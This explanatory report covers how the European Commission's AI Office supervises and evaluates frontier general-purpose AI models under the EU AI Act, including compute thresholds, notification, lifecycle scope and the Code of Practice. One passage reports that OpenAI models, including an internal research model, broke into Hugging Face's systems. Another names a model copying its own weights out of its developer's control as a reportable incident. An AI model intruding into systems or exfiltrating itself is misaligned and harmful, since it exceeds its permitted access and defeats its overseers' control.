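# How the European Commission evaluates frontier general-purpose AI models under the AI Act

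## The EU bodies that supervise advanced AI models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. Since August 2025 it has also placed duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For most of the Act, the 27 member states share enforcement with the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this arrangement a hybrid model.

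The Commission alone supervises GPAI models, and its AI Office does the work. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a model's provider, obtain access to the model for testing, order changes and impose fines. The provider is the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2 of the amended Act covers providers from outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

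### Models and systems

Which authority is in charge often depends on whether an AI model or an AI system is involved. A model is the trained network, while a system combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and connections to other software so that people can use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses a GPT model to write its answers. Many companies can build systems on the same model, and the European Commission gives this as its reason, in its questions and answers on GPAI, for wanting providers to understand their models well.

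The better-known parts of the Act concern AI systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts into four levels of risk according to their use. Software for sifting job applications is high-risk, for example, while most other software is not. A GPAI model has no single use, so it cannot be classified this way. Chapter V of the Act covers GPAI models separately, setting duties for all GPAI providers and heavier ones for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models.

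If a Dutch company licenses a model from an American company and uses it to build a tool for screening job applications, the Dutch company is the provider of the system and the American company remains the provider of the model. If the Dutch company thinks the American company has breached its duties on the model, it can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how to do so.

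### The Commission and its AI Office

The AI Office is an administrative unit inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, where a Commission decision of 24 January 2024 placed it. It sits some way below Henna Virkkunen, the Commission Executive Vice-President responsible for digital policy, whose portfolio is Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* shortens her title to Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, but there is no "technology sovereignty office" in Brussels.

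Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that the Commission was restructuring an existing AI unit to form the European AI Office and had chosen Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, to lead it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page now lists six units, two advisors and more than 125 staff. Two of the units are AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance. The rest deal with robotics, health, innovation policy and "AI for Societal Good". The office is therefore responsible for promoting AI in Europe as well as supervising frontier models, and its total headcount is a poor guide to how many people examine models.

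Formally, the Commission makes every decision. Article 3(47), reproduced in a note to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 65*, defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and provides that references to the Office mean the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the GPAI duties, and the Commission entrusts the work to the Office. Recital 31 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates that these powers are exclusive. The AI Office therefore lacks the independence of a national data protection authority. Its officials answer to a political leadership that also negotiates trade and technology policy with the governments of the countries where most frontier providers are based. It is hard to know from outside whether this affects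 any particular case, but the Act does not separate enforcement from those negotiations.

### The advisory bodies and the national authorities

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote and serves as the Board's secretariat, according to the European Commission's page on the Board. The Board gives advice and coordinates national practice. It also gathers member states' opinions on warnings about particular GPAI models and passes its findings to the Commission, according to *EU AI Act* by the law firm CMS. CMS thinks this role overlaps with the work of the AI Office and the scientific panel. A government that wants a model taken off the market can argue for that in the Board, but it cannot outvote the Commission.

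At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. The Irish Presidency of the Council chaired that meeting. Uuk expects the next meeting, the first under the new rules, in early March.

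The scientific panel matters more for the evaluation of frontier models. It has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and advises on subjects including systemic risk, model classification and evaluation methods. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair. The panel can also issue a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission then decides what to do.

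According to the European Commission's *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025), the Act's governance structure, including its advisory bodies, had to be in place by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still inviting experts to apply for the panel then. It announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, ten months late and two months before its enforcement powers began.

The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum at the same time. The Forum brings together companies, start-ups, academics and civil society groups. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and the standardisation bodies have permanent seats. The Forum's remit covers the whole Act, so frontier models are only one of its subjects. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, and the AI Office briefed them on its enforcement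 work, as Uuk also reports. They discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for future advice.

National authorities have enforcement powers over AI systems, but not over the models underlying them. Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, according to an overview by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. The most important here are the market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can act against those that break the rules. In the earlier example, the Dutch authority could act against the Dutch company's recruitment tool, but it could not order the American provider to submit the underlying model for testing.

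ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is separate from the Commission but supports DG CONNECT and that department's cybersecurity unit. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model that had prompted questions in the European Parliament about the EU's technical capacity. The offer was voluntary, and ENISA, which has a seat in the Forum, has no power under the AI Act to demand a GPAI model for testing. The Joint Research Centre, by contrast, is the Commission's own scientific service and includes the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The Commission's page on the AI Office lists that centre among those represented in the AI Board, although Article 65 gives membership only to the member states. The centre contributes expertise but does not take the decisions.

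### What the Digital Omnibus changed for the AI Office

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the rules on high-risk systems but also strengthens enforcement. Most coverage has treated it as a delay, a description that Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore calls incomplete. The AI Office gains most from the rewritten Article 75.

The earlier text of the AI Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying GPAI model. In July 2026 the European Union made that competence exclusive and extended it to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. The competence also covers AI systems that are, or are part of, the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act, the EU's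 law on online services. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date.

So if the American company in the example sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the tool and the model. The Dutch authority still supervises the Dutch company's rival tool, which is built on the same model. National authorities also supervise employers that use either tool, unless the employer belongs to the same group as the tool's provider. Even when a model and a system have the same maker, national authorities supervise systems tied to products under EU safety law (such as medical devices), systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. These exceptions do not apply to the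 platform and search-engine category.

A national authority that suspects a system supervised by the AI Office of breaching the AI Act can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not.

The wider competence came with tools much like those of a competition authority. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms during an inspection, make a company's promises legally binding and impose periodic penalty payments. However, the premises have to be in the EU, and the leading American providers do most of their development elsewhere. More importantly, these tools are for supervising *systems*. The Omnibus did not amend Articles 88 to 94, which contain the Commission's powers over GPAI models, so an inspection under Article 75a and a test of a model under Article 92 remain separate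 procedures. Information from an inspection may still be usable in supervising the underlying model. Article 75a restricts the use of collected information to the purposes of the AI Act, which would seem to include such supervision, though this interpretation is not settled.

### How models entered the law, and the dates that apply

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by intended use, which worked well enough for credit-scoring programs but poorly for a model that could write code, draft contracts and answer medical questions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI to its negotiating position of 6 December 2022. Parliament went further in its position of 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious, and proposed duties for what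 it called foundation models. The institutions reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023 (all three dates are from European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs). Under that agreement, all providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, and those whose models pose systemic risk have additional ones. Whether a model falls into the systemic-risk class depends partly on the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission created the AI Office to enforce the rules in January 2024, before Parliament had formally approved the Act.

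The Act then came into application in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on prohibited practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI providers' duties apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models apply, as does the AI Office's exclusive competence over certain systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
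| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The main rules for high-risk systems apply, in two groups |

The one-year gap between the duties and the powers exists because the Act's chapters apply from different dates. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, a notice from a German occupational safety body, lists the chapters that apply before the general date of 2 August 2026. The list includes Chapter V, which contains the GPAI duties, but not Chapter IX, which contains the Commission's powers over GPAI models. The Sorbonne Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* summarises the Commission guidelines that describe the extra time for older models. This extra time matters little at the frontier, where providers replace their leading models within months. The Omnibus changed the dates for high-risk systems but not those for GPAI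 models.

### Duty, power and capacity

Suppose a provider's new model might be able to break into computer networks. If the model has systemic risk, the provider has a *duty* to assess and reduce that risk, even if the Commission isn't examining the model. The Commission has the *power* to demand access to the model and test it. Learning anything from the test also requires the *capacity* to design realistic attacks, run them on enough computers, and tell whether a model that appears harmless really is or the test was badly built.

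Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. During that year, the AI Office received information and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and providers discuss how a company assesses and reduces risk. The Commission still turns to these dialogues first and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Even if a provider cooperates fully and shares its test results in a dialogue, this does not show that the Commission has used its power to evaluate a model, or that it could have produced the results itself.

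The AI Office's capacity has its own legal basis, but a weak one. Article 64, in the original text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII*, requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise and capabilities in AI through the Office. The Omnibus added a paragraph under which the Office is to have adequate resources for enforcement, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". Because of that qualification, the paragraph does not itself fund any posts, and the money still depends on the EU budget, which Parliament and the Council negotiate separately.

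## Which models are covered, and from what moment

The Commission can use its powers over a model only if it is general-purpose and has been placed on the EU market. The heavier duties, including testing, apply only if the model also has systemic risk. There is little dispute that the best-known commercial models meet these conditions. The harder cases are specialised scientific models, small models with unexpectedly strong abilities, and models that have been built but not released.

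### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider supplies the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

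The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold for generality, so developers can't tell from it alone whether their models qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rough test based on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, arithmetic steps such as a multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Recital 98 of the Act mentions a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, as a sign of generality. To find the matching amount of compute, the Commission looked at eight models of very roughly that size, whose training had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

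The European Commission recognises that the test can wrongly include some models and exclude others. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it produces text and was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model that fails the test can still qualify if, exceptionally, it is very versatile. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that relies on a different interpretation will probably have to defend it.

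### Two routes to systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on the model. Finally, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

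The standard is therefore relative. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to rise as the leading models improve.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to tying systemic risk to the frontier at all. They point out that ordinary models can cause large-scale discrimination or manipulation, and that research on systemic risk in finance has concentrated on how institutions interact and fail together, which the properties of a single component do not reveal. On their account, the Act may miss a modest model embedded in critical infrastructure while covering one that took a lot of compute to train but that hardly anyone relies on. This seems right as a criticism of the word "systemic". But the narrower definition gives the AI Office a short list of models to examine, and national authorities can still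 act against many harmful uses of ordinary models under the rules for AI systems.

Under Article 51, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can make its decision, known as designation, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

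When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission has to consider the criteria in *Annex XIII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu hosts a copy of the official text). *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises these criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, and the model's reach in the EU market. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the compute threshold.

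The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the Commission's online copy of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust it when technical progress makes this necessary, through delegated acts (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block). Hacker and colleagues describe the threshold as already under scrutiny.

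The guidelines also appear unchanged. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025 and still offered the same text in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the guidelines dates in April and July 2026, which might suggest a new version, but it describes the old criteria.

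### Estimating training compute

For many large language models, a one-line formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments from which the model learns. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network uses about two (a multiplication and an addition) to calculate a prediction, then about four more to work backwards and calculate how each parameter should change.

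Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the result is above it:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model would cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

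The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and ran at half that speed on average. The result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

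The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%. An error of that size would not put the 70-billion-parameter model over the threshold, but the choice of which computation to count might. The Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards the 10^25 threshold | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
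| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a parent model from which this one learns by distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |

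Generating synthetic training data can add enough compute to push a model's total over 10^25 operations. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used the 400-billion-parameter model to write private training data, about 4.6 trillion generated tokens would be enough to push the smaller model over. The compute used to train the larger model would still not count toward the smaller model's total.

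### Notification and rebuttal

Once a model meets the threshold, its provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* gives the same deadline for a provider that knows its model *will* meet the threshold. Companies reserve computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's training compute before the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have to notify the Commission before the model existed. It would report its estimate to two significant figures, here 3.6 × 10^25, and describe how it reached the figure.

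If the provider stays silent, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out and may fine the provider for the missing notification.

When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model, it may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. The obvious way is to use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the expected use of tools. It will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not help the argument, because a model with good filters still has the underlying capability. They are part of the provider's work on reducing the risk.

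The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Before the Commission rejects them, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond to it. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption and has since fallen far behind the frontier, which may become awkward as models age.

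### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies train an existing model further. The Commission does not want each of them to become a provider, so it again proposes a compute test. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or further training on about 5 trillion tokens. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other GPAI model.

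The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. A company whose changes to a systemic-risk model reach it takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. For the basic duties, it only has to document its own changes and the data it used to make them.

Small modifications, such as a short round of fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, can change how dangerous a model is with a tiny fraction of the original compute, but whoever makes them does not become a new provider. The guidelines justify the one-third test partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the systemic risk. This seems to imply that providers should foresee smaller modifications and include them in their own risk assessments, although the guidelines do not say so explicitly.

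### Three models that test the definitions

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is a family of models that works with proteins instead of sentences. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and the model fills in the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with the seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack. They judged that it could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They describe these judgements as subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

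Their legal argument does not depend on settling that disagreement. Recital 110 lists biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. But the Commission can only designate a model as having systemic risk if it is a GPAI model, and the guidelines' criteria for that include generating language, images or video. The guidelines also give a model for "weather patterns or physical systems" as an example outside the scope. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

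They suggest that the Commission could interpret generality more broadly and designate ESM3, revise the guidelines, or propose an amendment that separates systemic risk from general-purpose status. The Commission could take the first two steps on its own. They also consider controls outside the AI Act, such as export rules for biological models.

However, Qureshi and colleagues' compute figure needs correcting. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. With the 771 billion training tokens they cite, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Their figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version fails the Commission's test on compute as well as on language. Dropping the language criterion would then probably bring in the largest version, which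 users can reach only through the company's filtered service, but not the downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most. To cover that version, the Commission would need a test based on what the model can do in biology, which they also propose.

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model trains it by distillation, using a frontier model's answers, and it comes close to matching the frontier model. The compute used to train the frontier model does not count, so the total may stay under 10^25. Under the wording of Article 51(1)(a), the new model is in the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, because the compute figure only creates a presumption. But the European Commission interprets the duty to notify more narrowly. Until it adopts a delegated act with other indicators, only the compute tests trigger a notification.

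The developer could therefore stay silent without breaching the duty as the Commission understands it. The Commission or the scientific panel would have to notice the model and show that it deserves designation, and the extra duties would start only when the provider learned of the decision. Those duties could come late for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The law clearly allows designation here, but it may not happen if nobody is watching models of this size closely enough.

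An **open-weight model** is one whose weights, or trained parameters, are published so that anyone can download and run it. If the model is below the systemic-risk level, its provider can be exempt from the documentation duties and, if based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint an EU representative. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends once the model has systemic risk, so the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have the same duties whether or not it published the weights.

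To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model must have published weights and a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, though it accepts proportionate restrictions for safety. A model that people can use only on the provider's paid platform does not qualify either. Many models that developers call "open" could fail to meet one of these conditions.

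### When the duties begin

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. This clearly includes offering it for download, through a cloud service, inside a chatbot or through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The Act also almost certainly covers a model inside the provider's own commercial product, because recital 97 includes this case.

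The dispute is about whether Chapter V applies before a model reaches the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. The definition of a GPAI model has a similar exception, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these provisions suggest that a company with an unreleased model has no duties under Chapter V, and that the Commission has no provider to make demands of.

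The guidelines, however, suggest that obligations can apply before a model's release. They start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run and expect providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks continuously from then on. The European Commission also warns that providers outside the Code of Practice may face more requests for information and access throughout the lifecycle. It bases this on recital 114, which refers to measures along the entire lifecycle. It could also cite Article 52, which requires providers to notify it as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold. That duty would make little sense if nothing in the Act applied before release.

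Neither interpretation is fully convincing. The market-based one does not easily explain early notification. The lifecycle one relies heavily on non-binding guidelines and on recitals, which help to interpret a law but cannot create duties. The guidelines also refer to companies training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market, so even the Commission seems to assume a planned release. The most defensible position is probably that a planned release triggers notification, and an actual release makes the provider answerable for how it managed risk during development. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the point.

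The Act borrows its structure from product safety law, which focuses on the moment a product goes on sale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes models have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. An AI agent, which acts on its own over long periods, fits these assumptions badly and can do damage before it goes on sale.

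### Previews, internal models and accidents in testing

A company may offer a new model to a small group of customers first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If one of them is in the EU and uses the model commercially, the Act covers the model from that day under both interpretations. Placing a model on the market doesn't require a public launch or a minimum number of customers, and the European Commission's examples include providing a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. It is less clear whether access only for outside testing counts, since the research and testing exclusion could apply.

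If every partner is outside the EU, the market-based interpretation does not cover the model. The lifecycle interpretation would add duties during this period only if the company meant to bring the model to the EU later. But if a partner builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission regards the model as on the EU market and its developer as the provider. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the partner becomes the provider instead. A company can thus keep its most capable model out of the Commission's reach for a while by choosing its partners and writing its contracts carefully.

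Gardhouse and colleagues state that the Act also covers GPAI models whose output people use in the EU. The provision they cite, Article 2(1)(c), mentions only AI systems, so it is a weak basis for applying the GPAI duties to a preview held entirely abroad.

**A model for internal use.** Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, defines internal deployment in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Apollo is especially concerned about companies that use internally deployed models to automate AI research. Its full memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), sets out four ways to bring internal use within Article 2(1) and then examines the objections. Pistillo pays particular attention to Article 2(6), which exempts models that serve only scientific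 research and development.

The guidelines partly support Pistillo's position. Their list of ways to place a model on the market includes internal use that is "essential" to something the company supplies to others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Purely internal processes without such effects are in principle not covered, according to the compliance site SAIG's summary of recital 97. An unreleased model that a company uses to decide which European customers to suspend would probably be covered. If the model writes much of the code for a product that Europeans buy, coverage depends on whether that work counts as "essential". If it only runs experiments on future models, it is not covered under the market-based interpretation, and it is covered under the lifecycle interpretation only when the company plans a release.

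An internal model could also be covered because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. An internal version with extra training could therefore count as the same model as one the company already sells in the EU. A model from a new pre-training run would not be covered this way. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these a company is running, so the Commission might need the provider's documents just to find out whether it has jurisdiction.

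When the Act was written, it was hypothetical that an unreleased model could cause harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's report gave the "broadest confirmed role" to an internal-only research model. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts from this incident to argue that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house.

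On the market-based interpretation, causing harm does not place a model on the market, so Chapter V would not apply to a wholly separate research model. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that escapes from a closed test was not in a planned trial of that kind, and it would be odd if the accident turned the test into one. Even if the exclusion did not apply, Chapter V's obligations would apply only if someone counted as the model's provider. Other EU and national law, such as criminal law on computer intrusion, applies in any case.

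The lifecycle interpretation changes the result if the company later releases the model, or if the model shares a pre-training run with one already on the market. The incident is then part of the history that the provider must take into account. The European Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. If the company never releases the model or another from the same pre-training run, even the lifecycle interpretation gives the Commission little basis to act. A company that withholds a model because it finds it too dangerous to release may therefore also keep it beyond the powers meant for the most dangerous models.

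### Models from before August 2025

Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain an old model where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify what they cannot do. The Commission could designate models and decide on rebuttals from August 2025, a year before its other powers over GPAI models began. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

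Because the definition of a model is broad, the extra time for older models could also cover some newer versions. The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to an older model throughout its lifecycle, which includes any later training by the provider. A version released in 2026 could therefore qualify if it was built on a pre-training run whose first model went on sale in early 2025. A version from a new pre-training run could not, even if the company sold it under the old name.

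## What providers must test and report themselves

Under the AI Act, the company that provides a frontier model has the first duty to evaluate it. The Commission can run its own tests, but it will mostly judge evidence that others produced. If a provider misses a dangerous ability or tests for it badly, the documents that reach the AI Office will probably omit it.

It is practical for providers to test their own models because they have the model before anyone else does, along with the versions that lack safeguards, the training data and the computers needed for long tests.

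### The four duties in Article 55

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, every provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and carry out and document adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities;
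- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article doesn't specify which tests to run, how long to spend on them or what result would make a model too dangerous to sell. It does cover risks from a model's development, which somewhat supports the lifecycle interpretation of when the duties begin.

### The Code's legal weight and its signatories

The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while its Safety and Security chapter offers a way to meet Article 55. The Commission recognised the Code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed by EU* (2025).

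Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a provider less protection than meeting a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. A provider that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until one exists, Article 55 allows providers to "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but without that presumption. The difference may be small in day-to-day supervision, because the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory that drops one of the Code's measures hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it must show in another way that it meets the duty behind that measure.

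In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not listed. Kroet had reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The list had since become slightly shorter, but it still included every large company that MLex named that day.

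The number of signatures is a poor guide to how many companies the safety chapter affects. Companies without a systemic-risk model can also sign the chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing. The chapter's drafting chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, though they warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

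TechInformed reported that Meta called the Code too restrictive and that xAI criticised the chapters it rejected for "overreach". Both companies still have the same legal duties. A provider that stays outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain why they are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for every duty that applies to its models. The obvious approach would be to show what the company does in place of each of the Code's measures. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reports that providers that do not sign lose legal certainty.

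Signatories also had an easier first year. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines said the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

### From the framework to the risk scenarios

Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model has signed the Code, and its earlier models were already good at hacking. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied from the official text, contains ten commitments. The first is to write a Safety and Security Framework that explains how the company will assess risks, which results would lead it to add safeguards, what those safeguards would be, and who is responsible for each task. The Framework must also estimate when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

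The provider must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. Since the notification comes before the large pre-training run, the provider may have to commit to the framework while the model is still in training. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, the provider must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that it has stopped following the framework.

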